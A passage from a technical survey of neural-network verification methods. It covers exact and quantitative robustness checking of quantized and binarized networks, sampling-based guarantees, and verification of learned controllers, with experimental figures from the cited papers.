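y = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ + 4v₄ + 5v₅

z < 1.5v₁ + 2.5v₂ + 3.5v₃ + 4.5v₄ + 5.5v₅

z ≥ 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 2.5v₃ + 3.5v₄ + 4.5v₅

The first line selects exactly one step of the staircase, and the second sets the output to the height of that step. The last two force z to lie in the interval for that step. At the original input, z = 3.125 lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so only v₃ = 1 satisfies both inequalities, and y = 3. If the range of z reaches the ends of the scale, numbers of very large magnitude replace the outermost limits, because clamping maps all values beyond each limit to the same output.

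Without the ranges, the same neuron would need 64 variables, one for each value from 0 to 63. The interval step is thus as important for QVIP as for the SMT method, and both take it from the same source in program analysis. To check local robustness, Zhang and colleagues add constraints that require some other class to win, so any solution is a counterexample. The encoding also follows the network's rule for ties, which matters because small integer outputs are often equal.

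The encoding is exact, but a proof also depends on how the chip rounds and how the solver computes. The constraints round 2.5 up to 3, so they would be wrong for a chip that rounds halves to the nearest even number. Gurobi, the optimiser that QVIP uses, does not accept strict inequalities, so QVIP replaces "z < 3.5" with the condition that z is at most 3.5 minus a tiny constant. The replacement is still exact because z moves in steps of 1/16. But Gurobi computes in floating point, a practice for which the ISCAS group had criticised Reluplex and Planet.

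### QVIP against the SMT verifier

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the SMT verifier on four 6-bit networks, using the inputs from the earlier study. Each tool had two hours per problem. The table shows the share of problems solved on a single processor thread, according to how many brightness levels each pixel may shift.

| Hidden neurons | Verifier | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
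|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (digits) | SMT | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 (digits) | SMT | 83.7% | 22% | 4.2% | 0% |
| | QVIP | 100% | 97% | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 | SMT | 42% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | QVIP | 98% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 20.4% |
| 64 (clothing) | SMT | 87.4% | 81.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

The SMT verifier took 13.7 hours in total on the problems it could solve, while QVIP took less than two and a half minutes on the same problems. The researchers suspect that the many if-then-else choices in the bit-level formulas slow the SMT solver down.

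The paper's count of 858 to 894 neurons per network includes the 784 pixels and ten outputs, so the hidden layers contain only 64 to 100 neurons. Results are much worse when these neurons are split into two layers. At four levels, 28 threads raised QVIP's share on the two-layer network only from 20.4 to 24.5 per cent. The sizes are also in some doubt, because Zhang and colleagues list the first and last networks as taken from the earlier study and give them one hidden layer, whereas Henzinger and colleagues describe a second one with 32 neurons.

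### Choosing the number of bits

QVIP also shows how the number of bits affects robustness. The researchers trained the three digit classifiers at widths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, taking the rounding into account during training. They then allowed larger changes, up to 30 brightness levels. For the network with 100 hidden neurons, QVIP with 28 threads solved the following shares:

| Bits | 2 levels | 4 levels | 6 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels | 30 levels |
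|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 95.9% | 72.2% | 64.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 97% | 87.9% | 61% | 27.6% | 68.8% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |

The 10-bit network was the easiest to verify, even though its neurons have more steps, and most of its problems took about a second or less. The pattern within each row suggests why. Robustness is easy to prove when the permitted change is small, and a counterexample is easy to find when it is large, so the hard cases lie near the largest change that the network can withstand. The networks with more bits were more robust, so their hard cases occurred at larger changes.

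All 12 digit classifiers classified between 96.8 and 97.6 per cent of test images correctly, so a developer who chose the bit width by accuracy alone could pick 4 bits and lose much of the robustness without noticing. However, the evidence comes from one trained network for each combination of size and bit width, and earlier work by Giacobbe and colleagues found no steady trend between bit width and robustness when rounding came after training.

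To compare two bit widths directly, the researchers computed the maximum robustness radius, the largest change per pixel for which a proof exists. The inputs are integers, so this radius is a whole number, and QVIP finds it by binary search. For the network with 64 hidden neurons, the average radius was 5 levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. QVIP finished within two hours for only 59 of the 100 images at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits, so the averages leave out the hardest images and may cover different images at the two widths. Finished computations took about 17 minutes on average.

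### Bounding the difference between two networks

Instead of verifying a quantized network from scratch, one can bound how far its outputs differ from those of the original. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) aims to prove that this difference stays below a limit ε for every input in a given set. It builds on differential verification, which software researchers developed to check a new version of a program against the old one. Earlier tools applied this method to pairs of networks, but they could handle only quantized weights, not quantized activations. In one small example in the paper, the largest error is 0.044 when only the weights are quantized and 0.067 when the activations are too.

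The obvious method computes an output range for each network and subtracts one range from the other. This is very imprecise because, like interval arithmetic on the small network, it ignores the shared inputs. QEBVerif follows the difference itself from layer to layer. Let w and x be a weight and an input of the original network, and w′ and x′ their rounded versions. Then

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x

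The first term carries forward the error already built up, the second adds the error in the weight, and a further term accounts for rounding the neuron's output.

One step from the paper's example shows what this gains. A neuron has weights 1.2 and −0.2, which quantization changes to 1.25 and −0.25. Its two inputs lie in [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6]. Their quantized versions are slightly smaller, by between 0.025 and 0.05 for the first and by between 0.0125 and 0.0375 for the second. The quantized neuron outputs multiples of 0.25, so rounding can add or remove up to 0.125. The smallest and largest possible differences are therefore

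1.25(−0.05) − 0.25(−0.0125) + 0.05(0.4) − 0.05(0.6) − 0.125 ≈ −0.194

1.25(−0.025) − 0.25(−0.0375) + 0.05(0.8) − 0.05(0.2) + 0.125 ≈ 0.133

Bounding the two neurons separately would give [0.36, 0.92] for the original and [0.25, 1] for the quantized one. Subtracting these ranges gives [−0.67, 0.64], which is four times as wide. About three-quarters of the narrower interval's width comes from rounding the output, which helps explain why the researchers found tighter bounds at higher bit widths.

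In this example both neurons always stay on the sloping part of their activation functions, so the difference passes through unchanged. In general, QEBVerif has to distinguish 18 cases, which combine three patterns for the ReLU (always active, always inactive or uncertain) with six for the clamped neuron. The clamped neuron has more patterns because its range can also reach the upper limit. A more precise but slower version of the analysis, based on DeepPoly, uses linear expressions for the difference instead of plain intervals.

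When the bounds are too loose to prove the limit ε, QEBVerif encodes both networks in a single mixed-integer program and uses an optimiser to search for an input where the difference reaches ε. This fallback makes the method complete. QEBVerif also adds the difference ranges of the hidden neurons as constraints, which make the program larger but, according to Zhang and colleagues, help a great deal on hard problems.

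The researchers tested QEBVerif on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and digit classifiers with 310 to 4,890 neurons and widths of 4 to 10 bits. As in the QVIP experiments, these counts appear to include inputs and outputs. If so, the largest digit classifier had 4,096 hidden neurons, far more than QVIP handled. The researchers report that both versions of the difference analysis proved many more limits than subtracting separate ranges did, and that the optimiser then settled many of the remaining problems.

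A bound on the difference between the original and quantized networks' outputs does not by itself prove that the quantized network is robust. In the classification tasks, QEBVerif bounds the error only for the predicted class's score, so another class's score might rise. Transferring a robustness proof would require an error bound ε for every class and a proof that the original network's winning score leads by at least 2ε for every input in the set. The extra work could be worthwhile when the real-valued network is already verified, because its proof would then also support the quantized version.

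### Flipped bits in stored weights

Robustness proofs assume that the weights in memory are correct. In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes a few bits of a network's parameters in memory to cause harmful behaviour. The effect of a flip depends on the bit's position. An 8-bit signed weight of 3 becomes 2 if the lowest bit flips and −125 if the highest one does. In a 32-bit floating-point number the change can be far larger, since flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. This is one reason to expect quantized networks to resist such attacks better than floating-point ones.

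In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang and Huang (2025) aim to prove that no bit-flip attack can succeed, or to identify every vulnerable parameter. They present their tool, BFAVerifier, as the first verifier for this property. Local robustness varies only the input, whereas this property also varies the network. Checking every altered network separately would take too long. The digit classifier that Henzinger and colleagues used has 52,650 parameters, which at 8 bits each makes 421,200 possible single flips and almost 90 billion pairs of flips.

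BFAVerifier treats the attacked parameters as symbols and computes which outputs they can lead to, using an abstract domain designed for this purpose. Plain intervals would be too imprecise. One flip can change a weight of 3 to −125, 1, 2, 7, 11, 19, 35 or 67, and the smallest interval that covers these values also contains 185 integers that no single flip can produce. The researchers state that their domain is sound, so a proof that no attack succeeds covers every flip in the class they consider.

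## Counting and sampling the inputs that fail

QVIP and the other exact verifiers for quantized networks return yes or no, so a network that fails on one input in a billion gets the same result as one that fails on half of them. Quantitative verification, which DeepSRGR attempted by bounding volumes, measures the proportion of inputs that fail. This suits neural networks because, as the survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) notes, a few counterexamples seem acceptable for them.

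A quantitative answer can take three forms:

- An exact count gives the number of inputs in the set that fail.
- A count within a proven factor may be wrong, but only by a limited ratio. With a chosen probability, it lies between the true number divided by 1 + ε and the true number multiplied by 1 + ε.
- A statistical estimate comes from running the network on random inputs. It limits the failing share at a stated confidence level, for inputs drawn in the same way.

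These forms differ most when failures are rare. If no input fails, the true count is zero, and so is every number within a fixed factor of it. Both kinds of count can therefore distinguish a network with no failing inputs from one that fails on one input in a billion, whereas a random sample would almost certainly miss the failing input.

### A neuron with four inputs to check

Exact counting is practical for small binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. If the inputs are also −1 or +1, as with black and white pixels, the input set is finite and every neuron follows a simple counting rule.

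Suppose a neuron fires if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, where each input is −1 or +1. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron fires only if all three inputs are +1. If the original input is (1, 1, 1) and an attacker may flip at most one value, the four possible inputs are the original and the three with a single −1. The neuron fires only on the original, so 3 of the 4 inputs change the output.

With ε = 0.8, the proven factor allows any count from 1.7 to 5.4. An estimate from 1,000 random draws would be within about three percentage points of the 75 per cent failing share, at 95 per cent confidence.

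Every neuron in a binarized network reduces to a rule of the form "at least k of these n statements are true". Each statement is that a particular input is +1, or −1 if its weight is negative. Biases and normalisation layers may contain real numbers, but they only change k. Two tools, one from Singapore and one from Shanghai, start from this reduction and count the failing inputs in different ways.

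### NPAQ

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presented NPAQ, a tool from the National University of Singapore. NPAQ turns the network and the property into one large logical formula whose solutions are the inputs to count.

The translation must not change the number of solutions. To express "at least k of n", NPAQ uses a circuit that sorts the n bits, so that the k-th sorted bit is 1 exactly when the rule holds. The circuit adds helper variables, which can cause one input to be counted several times. For example, if the rule is that x₁ and x₃ must both be true, the circuit has two output bits but the formula fixes only one of them, so the formula has two solutions although only one input meets the rule. NPAQ therefore counts distinct settings of the input variables and ignores the helpers. Baluta and colleagues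 prove that their translation preserves this count.

Exact counting is at least as hard as any problem in the class #P, which contains the counting versions of NP problems. NPAQ therefore estimates the count by hashing. It adds random conditions, such as requiring a randomly chosen group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Each condition removes about half of the solutions, so ten conditions leave about one in 1,024. A solver then lists the remaining solutions. If it finds 60, the estimate is 60 × 1,024 = 61,440. Repeating the process with new random conditions raises confidence in the estimate.

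The solver searches for failing inputs directly, so the guarantee holds no matter how rare they are. Random sampling would need an impractical number of samples to match this. Baluta and colleagues show that a general sampling method with the same guarantee would make all NP problems solvable by fast randomised algorithms, which few theorists expect.

The researchers tested NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, trained on census records and on digits reduced to 10 by 10 black and white pixels. They set ε to 0.8 and the confidence to 80 per cent. NPAQ solved 97.1 per cent of 1,056 formulas within a limit of 24 hours per formula. Building a formula took a minute at most, so nearly all the time went into counting. When they reduced ε to 0.1, three test formulas took about 16 times as long, but the counts changed by at most about 10 per cent.

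Baluta and colleagues used counting to test a defence. They retrained four networks on adversarial examples to produce 16 hardened versions, then counted the failing inputs within two pixel flips of 30 images. The original network had fewer in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which they take as support for earlier claims that plain binarized networks can be more robust than hardened ones. But in ten of those 11 cases, the two averages differ by less than a factor of 1.8, the error the guarantee allows for each count. Averaging over images may reduce the error, but the guarantee does not cover that.

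### BDD4BNN

Zhang Yedi, Fu Song and their co-authors at ShanghaiTech and the University of Surrey count the failing inputs exactly. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) converts a binarized network into binary decision diagrams, which are graphs where each node stands for one bit, whose value determines which branch to follow. Every path ends at 1 (true) or 0 (false). Model checkers have long used these diagrams because they store identical parts only once.

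A single neuron gives a small diagram, because deciding whether at least k of n statements are true only requires keeping track of how many have been true and how many false so far. The diagram has at most k(n − k + 1) nodes. For a neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50, at most 2,550 nodes describe its behaviour on all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of input values.

BDD4BNN combines these diagrams one block at a time, where a block is a layer of neurons with its normalisation:

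1. It builds a diagram of the permitted inputs, which is again an "at least k of n" rule. For the neuron above, at least two of the three values must be unchanged.
2. It builds a diagram for each neuron in the first block, restricts it to the permitted inputs, and joins the diagrams.
3. For the next block, it considers only the patterns that the previous block can produce. It joins the two blocks and removes the bits that passed between them.
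4. After the last block it has one diagram per class, containing the inputs that the network assigns to that class.

Counting the inputs in a finished diagram means adding the counts of the two branches at each node, from the bottom up, which takes time proportional to the diagram's size. The number of failing inputs is the size of the input set minus the count for the correct class. The diagrams also show which wrong classes occur and how often. If the user then allows more flips, BDD4BNN adds the new inputs without starting again.

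The main obstacle is that the joined diagrams can become enormous. For a network with 36 inputs and no limit on flips, BDD4BNN needed three hours and about 153 million nodes. On a network with 64 inputs, it timed out after eight hours. Limiting the number of flips helps a great deal. In tests on eight larger networks with ten images each, the tool succeeded in all 80 cases with up to four flips, 75 with five, and 48 with six. The largest networks had 784 inputs and 180 or 200 hidden neurons. Allowing up to four flips gives about 15.7 billion possible images for these networks, and BDD4BNN handled them in an average of 7 seconds for one network and 17 for the other. The number of neurons per layer seems to matter more than the number of inputs.

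Zhang and colleagues compared the tool with NPAQ at its usual settings. The table shows averages over the images for three of the four networks.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Flips | Exact failing share | NPAQ's estimate | Time, BDD4BNN | Time, NPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 35.8% | 17.3% | 0.65 s | 271 s |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 36.7% | 25.0% | 662 s | 3,862 s |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 2 | 44.8% | 31.7% | 0.14 s | 188 s |
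| 100 | 50, 20 | 4 | 44.7% | 40.0% | 45 s | 1,862 s |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 9.3% | 3.9% | 5.5 s | 3,831 s |

The shares of failing inputs are high partly because some networks misclassified the original image. The first network in the table misclassified four of the ten images. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster. Its speed advantage shrank with more flips on the three networks with 100 inputs, but grew on the one with 784.

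NPAQ solved 115 of the 120 problems, and 89 of its 115 estimates (77 per cent) fell within the guaranteed factor of 1.8, just below the guaranteed rate of 80 per cent. This is weak evidence against the guarantee, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a shortfall. If each estimate had an independent 80 per cent chance of falling within that factor, a result this low would still occur about one time in four.

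For the fourth network, with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the BDD4BNN paper reports that an average of 97.1 per cent of inputs within four flips fail, up from 25.7 per cent within three. The 97.1 per cent figure must be wrong, because another table in the paper shows that for four of the ten images, at most 3 per cent of the inputs within four flips fail. It may be only a misprint. NPAQ estimated 32.2 per cent for the same case.

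### Why 299 samples can be enough

Neither counting method can handle networks anywhere near the size of a modern image classifier. Sampling can, because the number of samples needed depends on the share of inputs that fail, not on the size of the network.

Suppose a share p of the inputs fails, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent or more, this chance is at most 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants it to be below 5 per cent:

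0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

With 299 samples and no failure, the tester can therefore claim at 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs fail. The confidence level describes the procedure, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a network if 1 per cent or more of its inputs fail. Stricter claims need more samples. To claim at 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the inputs fail, the tester needs 4,603 samples with no failure.

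This simple test has to stop at the first failure. A network that fails on 0.5 per cent of its inputs meets the 1 per cent limit, but a sample of 299 inputs would include at least one failure more than three-quarters of the time. A more useful test has to allow some failures.

### PROVERO

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents such a test, called PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ for the failing share, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the true share is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share exceeds θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. In between, it may return either.

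The straightforward approach is to estimate the share to within η/2 and compare it with the threshold. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes more than 55 million samples. Most of that effort is unnecessary if the true share is far from 10 per cent. PROVERO therefore begins with easier questions. To distinguish a share of at most θ₁ from one above θ₂, it needs

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

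samples. Distinguishing 15 per cent from 25 per cent takes about 875, whereas distinguishing 10 per cent from 10.1 per cent takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO starts with wide gaps on both sides of the threshold and halves them until one test gives a clear answer. Because it may run several tests, it divides δ among them, which raises the numbers slightly. If the true share is 30 per cent, it needs 4,246 samples in all.

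PROVERO only needs to run the network, so it works for any architecture, including networks that add random noise to their calculations. Baluta and colleagues tested it on 38 networks with about 3,000 to 50 million hidden units. On the five largest, all classifiers of ordinary photographs, ERAN (the ETH Zurich verifier that includes DeepPoly) ran out of time on every problem. PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image and gave a clear answer in more than 98 per cent of cases. It needed about 740,000 samples per image for one of these networks. However, the permitted changes were small. For the large networks, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes could be at most 14/255, which is much stricter than allowing every pixel to change by 14/255.

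### Where random inputs do not go

A guarantee from sampling holds for the distribution that supplied the samples. NPAQ's experiments on planted triggers show how much the choice of distribution matters. In these attacks, someone trains a network to give a certain answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. For one network, the attack worked on 77.7 per cent of the test images with the pattern, but on only 0.19 per cent of all possible inputs with it. Most possible inputs look like noise, so a share computed over all of them may be very different from the share among images the network will receive. PROVERO requires the user to choose a distribution and accepts any that the user can sample from.

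An adversary poses a harder problem because an attacker searches for the rare failing input instead of drawing inputs at random. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to 1 unit, and a classifier changes its decision when the changes add up to more than 100. Random changes mostly cancel out. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(784/3) ≈ 16, so it reaches 100 less than once in 100 million tries, and PROVERO would almost certainly return "yes" at any threshold it could test in practice. An attacker only has to raise every pixel by 0.13 units, about an eighth of the permitted distance, to change the decision.

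Real networks show the same gap. In *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), at the Institute of Software in Beijing and Queen's University Belfast, compared PROVERO with ERAN and a standard gradient attack on 12 digit classifiers. They looked for the largest distance at which each method would accept a network as robust. PROVERO's distance was usually above 100 of the 255 brightness levels and larger than the distance at which the attack found counterexamples. PROVERO's guarantee was still correct, because it only concerns the share of inputs that fail, but a user who read it as a limit on what an attacker could do would be badly misled.

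### DeepPAC

Li and colleagues responded with DeepPAC, which uses the samples to learn a simple model of the network and then checks that model at its worst point. The model approximates the difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score, which must stay negative. DeepPAC fits a linear function to this difference so that the largest error on any sample, called the margin λ, is as small as possible.

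A theorem from control engineering limits how often new inputs fall outside the margin. To be confident, with error probability δ, that at most a share s of inputs does so, it is enough to draw

K ≥ (2/s) × (ln(1/δ) + number of unknowns)

samples. The paper's small example has two inputs between −1 and 1, so the unknowns are three coefficients and λ. With s = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives 2,182 samples. The fitted function is −22.4 + 2.8x₁ − 9.1x₂, with a margin of 9.8. It is largest at the corner (1, −1), where it equals −10.5. Adding the margin gives −0.7, which is still negative, so DeepPAC accepts the network.

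For the classifier with 784 pixels, DeepPAC would learn the sum exactly and reject the classifier at the corner where every pixel rises by 1, even though no sample would come near that corner. In experiments on digit classifiers, DeepPAC's distances mostly fell between those that ERAN could prove and those at which the attack succeeded. The true answer must lie in that range.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Fitting all the coefficients at once would take about 30 million samples at the same settings. DeepPAC estimates the coefficients in stages, starting with blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and refining only those that seem to matter most. Fixing coefficients in advance leaves fewer unknowns to fit, which reduced the number of samples to 121,600. A poor estimate makes the margin λ larger but does not invalidate the guarantee, provided that the margin is set using fresh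 samples.

Li and colleagues also tested two large photograph classifiers, both trained to resist attacks, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. On 50 images from a ten-class subset, DeepPAC accepted 30 for one network and 29 for the other, in under half an hour each. The attack found a counterexample for one image per network, so about 20 images were left undecided for each. With all 1,000 classes, DeepPAC accepted 10 and 6 of 50.

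DeepPAC also works on networks that the user cannot inspect. The researchers applied it to Baidu's commercial image-recognition service with a photograph of a dandelion. DeepPAC did not accept the service as robust, and the worst corner of the linear model was a real counterexample, which the service labelled "sky".

DeepPAC's formal guarantee is nevertheless the same kind as PROVERO's. Li and colleagues prove that if DeepPAC accepts a network, then with the stated confidence at most a share s of the inputs fails. The condition is stricter, but it does not exclude rare failures. If the network departs sharply from the linear function near a corner that no sample reaches, DeepPAC will not detect the difference. Its better agreement with attacks was found in experiments and depends on networks behaving almost linearly over small distances.

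### The case for measuring the share anyway

Baluta and colleagues raise the objection about adversaries themselves in the PROVERO paper. One of their replies concerns randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The result depends on the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies, so a network with a tiny failing region close to the input can be a better basis for this defence than one with a large failing region further away. The argument is sound, but it applies only to systems that use such a vote.

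Baluta and colleagues also argue that the distance to the nearest counterexample is hard to find for large networks. Attacks give only upper limits, which fall as attacks improve, and verifiers that prove lower limits run out of time. As a substitute, they propose the largest distance at which PROVERO still finds that less than 0.1 per cent of inputs fail. For 25 images per network, they compared this distance with the distance at which a gradient attack succeeded. The correlation within each network averaged 0.86, but was only 0.58 for one large photograph classifier.

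A high correlation shows that images which resist random changes also tend to resist attacks, but the two distances can still be far apart, as Li and colleagues found. The correlations come from comparing images within one network, so they give only indirect support for ranking different networks by this measure, one of the uses that Baluta and colleagues suggest.

The case for counting or sampling failures is stronger when no adversary is choosing the inputs. Baluta and colleagues point to proposals that safety standards for self-driving cars should set maximum failure rates for object-recognition systems. A sampling test can check whether a network of any size stays within such a limit, if the samples resemble what the car will meet on the road.

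## Training controllers on abstract states so that they can be verified

The methods described so far check a network's response to a single set of inputs. A network that controls a system makes many decisions, and each one affects its next input. At every step, the network receives the system's state, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action, such as how much force to apply. The system's dynamics, which are the equations describing how it moves, then determine the next state. A typical property to verify is that the system reaches a goal region without entering an unsafe one.

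Reachability analysis checks such properties by computing, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. Developers usually train these controllers with reinforcement learning, which gives the network a numerical reward after each step.

### Errors that grow at every step

A system with one state variable x shows the difficulty. Suppose its dynamics are x′ = x + 0.1a, where a is the action, and the network has learned exactly a = −x. The next state is 0.9x, so any set of states shrinks by a tenth at each step. If x is between 0.5 and 0.75, the next state is between 0.45 and 0.675.

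A verifier that bounds the action separately computes that a lies in [−0.75, −0.5] and that the next state lies in [0.425, 0.7]. Its set gets 10% wider at each step instead of shrinking. After ten steps it is 0.65 wide, while the true set is 0.09 wide.

The established tools Polar and Verisig 2.0 reduce this error by replacing the network with a polynomial plus an error interval, which preserves much of the link between state and action, but the errors can still build up. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) ran Polar on a system with two state variables, starting from a square of width 0.2. Most of the error came from the network, whose error interval was ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth, compared with ±0.17 and ±0.46 for the dynamics.

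### One action for each cell

Min Zhang's group at East China Normal University, which also developed NeWise, changes the network's input to avoid having to approximate the network. The group cuts the range of each state variable into intervals, which divides the state space into box-shaped cells. Instead of the exact state, the network receives the current cell's lower and upper bounds for each variable, so a system with n state variables needs a network with 2n inputs. All states in a cell produce the same input and therefore the same action.

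A verifier can find the action shared by every state in a cell by running the network once, without knowing the network's weights, size or activation function. PROVERO also treats the network as a black box, but its guarantee is statistical.

With the same dynamics and cells of width 0.25, the network might return −1 for the cell [0.5, 0.75]. Every state in the cell then moves down by 0.1, so the next set is [0.4, 0.65]. This set is exact and no wider than the cell. It touches two cells, [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.75], so the verifier runs the network once for each to compute the following step. With nonlinear dynamics, the verifier still has to enclose the next set in a box, but the action is constant within each cell, so that calculation doesn't involve the network.

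### Trainify

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, combined this idea with abstraction refinement. The team included a researcher at Huawei International in Singapore. Their tool repeats four steps:

1. It trains the network on a coarse grid of cells with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. It builds a graph with one node per cell and an arrow from each cell to every cell that its next set touches.
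3. It uses a model checker to test the required properties on the graph.
4. If a property fails, it splits the cells where the failure occurs and continues training on the finer grid.

The user writes properties in ACTL, a logic for statements about all paths through a graph. For example, a property can state that a car in a valley always reaches the hilltop eventually, or that its speed exceeds 0.02 whenever its position is within 0.05 of 0.2. The graph includes every move the system can make and possibly others, so a property proved on the graph also holds for the system, but a property that fails on the graph may still hold for the system.

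The example above produces such a false alarm if the network returns −1 everywhere and the property is that x eventually falls below 0.5. From any state in [0.5, 0.75], x falls below 0.5 within three steps. But this cell's next set overlaps the cell, so the graph has an arrow from the cell to itself and therefore a path that never leaves it. Halving the cell is not enough, because the upper half [0.625, 0.75] moves to [0.525, 0.65] and still overlaps itself. Halving again makes the cells 0.0625 wide, less than the distance the state moves in one step, so no cell has an arrow to itself and the property holds on the graph.

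Trainify splits cells without checking whether a counterexample is real, which can lead to extra rounds of training. It splits only along the variables that the property mentions, because halving all n variables would turn each cell into 2ⁿ cells.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property on six classic control tasks, and Trainify produced a verified controller for all 16. They also trained networks conventionally and checked them with Verisig 2.0, which verified eight of the 16 cases. This comparison overstates the difference in safety, because Verisig did not support the property in six of the other eight cases. Verisig returned "unknown" in the remaining two. Simulation found violations in those two and in one of the unsupported cases.

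Trainify's verification time hardly depended on the size of the network. When the car's network had two layers of 200 neurons, a round of verification took 29 seconds, compared with 3,709 for Verisig. The number of state variables mattered more. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, which has four, a round of verification took 3,266 seconds. On one task, a round of training took 495 seconds instead of 239, though Jin and colleagues describe the extra training time as slight.

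The controllers earned about as much reward as the conventional ones. They did better in four of ten comparisons, equally well in four and worse in two. The two worse results were on the same task, where the reward was about 12 per cent lower. The controllers also lost reward more slowly when the researchers added moderate noise to the states. A small error often leaves the state in the same cell, so the action does not change.

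Trainify may be unsound because it computes the ends of each next set with SciPy, a general numerical library. A numerical optimiser may miss the true maximum, which would make the next set too small, and the graph could then omit a real move.

### Following the reachable set

Tian and colleagues, including Guy Katz of the Reluplex team, moved the cells into the network. They added a layer after the input that rounds each value down and up to the edges of its cell. With cells of width 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights into this layer stay fixed, and existing algorithms can train the rest of the network without modification.

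Their tool, BBReach, is more precise than Trainify's graph because it keeps the next set instead of replacing it with whole cells. In the example, Trainify continues from all of [0.25, 0.75], while BBReach continues from [0.4, 0.65]. At each step it does the following:

- It cuts the current set along the cell edges, here into [0.4, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.65].
- It runs the network once for each piece and encloses the piece's next states in a box, using Ariadne, a library that also bounds its own approximation errors.
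- It merges boxes that overlap or nearly touch. If the network returns −1 on both pieces, the boxes [0.3, 0.4] and [0.4, 0.55] become [0.3, 0.55].

Merging can make the set slightly too large, but without it the number of boxes grew rapidly in the experiments.

The researchers tested BBReach on seven tasks with two to six state variables and four networks per task, and it verified all 28 cases. Polar verified 24 and Verisig 2.0 verified 11, but Verisig does not support ReLU networks, which were half of the cases. The table gives times in seconds on one processor core for some of the tanh networks.

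| State variables | Hidden layers | BBReach | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 20 | 45.7 | 17 | 45 |
| 2 | 3 of 100 | 42.8 | 125 | 413 |
| 3 | 4 of 200 | 8.2 | 157 | 1,443 |
| 4 | 4 of 100 | 112.3 | did not finish | did not finish |
| 6 | 4 of 100 | 15.2 | 677 | 2,617 |

The reported speed-up of up to 182 times over Polar compares BBReach on 20 cores with Polar on one. With one core each, BBReach was up to 45 times faster, and Polar was faster in seven cases. On four of the seven tasks, all three tools computed nearly the same sets. The large differences in tightness came from two tasks. In one of them, Verisig's bound on the action reached 10⁷ before the tool stopped.

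BBReach needs a network with the rounding layer, while the other two tools analysed conventional networks with the same architecture. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the training method and the analysis. On one task, simulation suggested that the conventional network also met the property, so the other tools probably failed there because their analysis was imprecise.

Over five training runs per case, networks with the rounding layer reached about the same reward as those without it and took at most eight seconds longer to train.

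BBReach cannot verify a controller that someone has already trained without cells. For that, a user still needs Polar, Verisig or a similar tool.

### Barrier certificates

BBReach assumes that the network receives the true state. Real sensors make errors, so a network may act on the wrong cell. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies controllers whose sensors add random errors. Singapore's National Research Foundation helped fund both this work and BBReach.

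Instead of following a set of states through time, their tool, UniQQ, looks for a barrier certificate. This is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- At each step, B(next state) ≤ (1 − λ)B(state), for some constant λ above 0 and at most 1.

The last condition means that B can never rise from zero or below to a positive value, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the example with a = −x, suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 0.5 is a barrier certificate, because it is at most −0.25 at the start and at least 0.5 in the unsafe region, and 0.81x² − 0.5 is always less than 0.9(x² − 0.5). This short calculation proves safety for an unlimited number of steps, without accumulating error.

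When sensors can have errors, the last condition must hold for every possible error. The certificate then also holds against an attacker who chooses the errors within the permitted range. If the errors can be large, such a certificate may not exist, and UniQQ uses probabilities instead.

### Martingales

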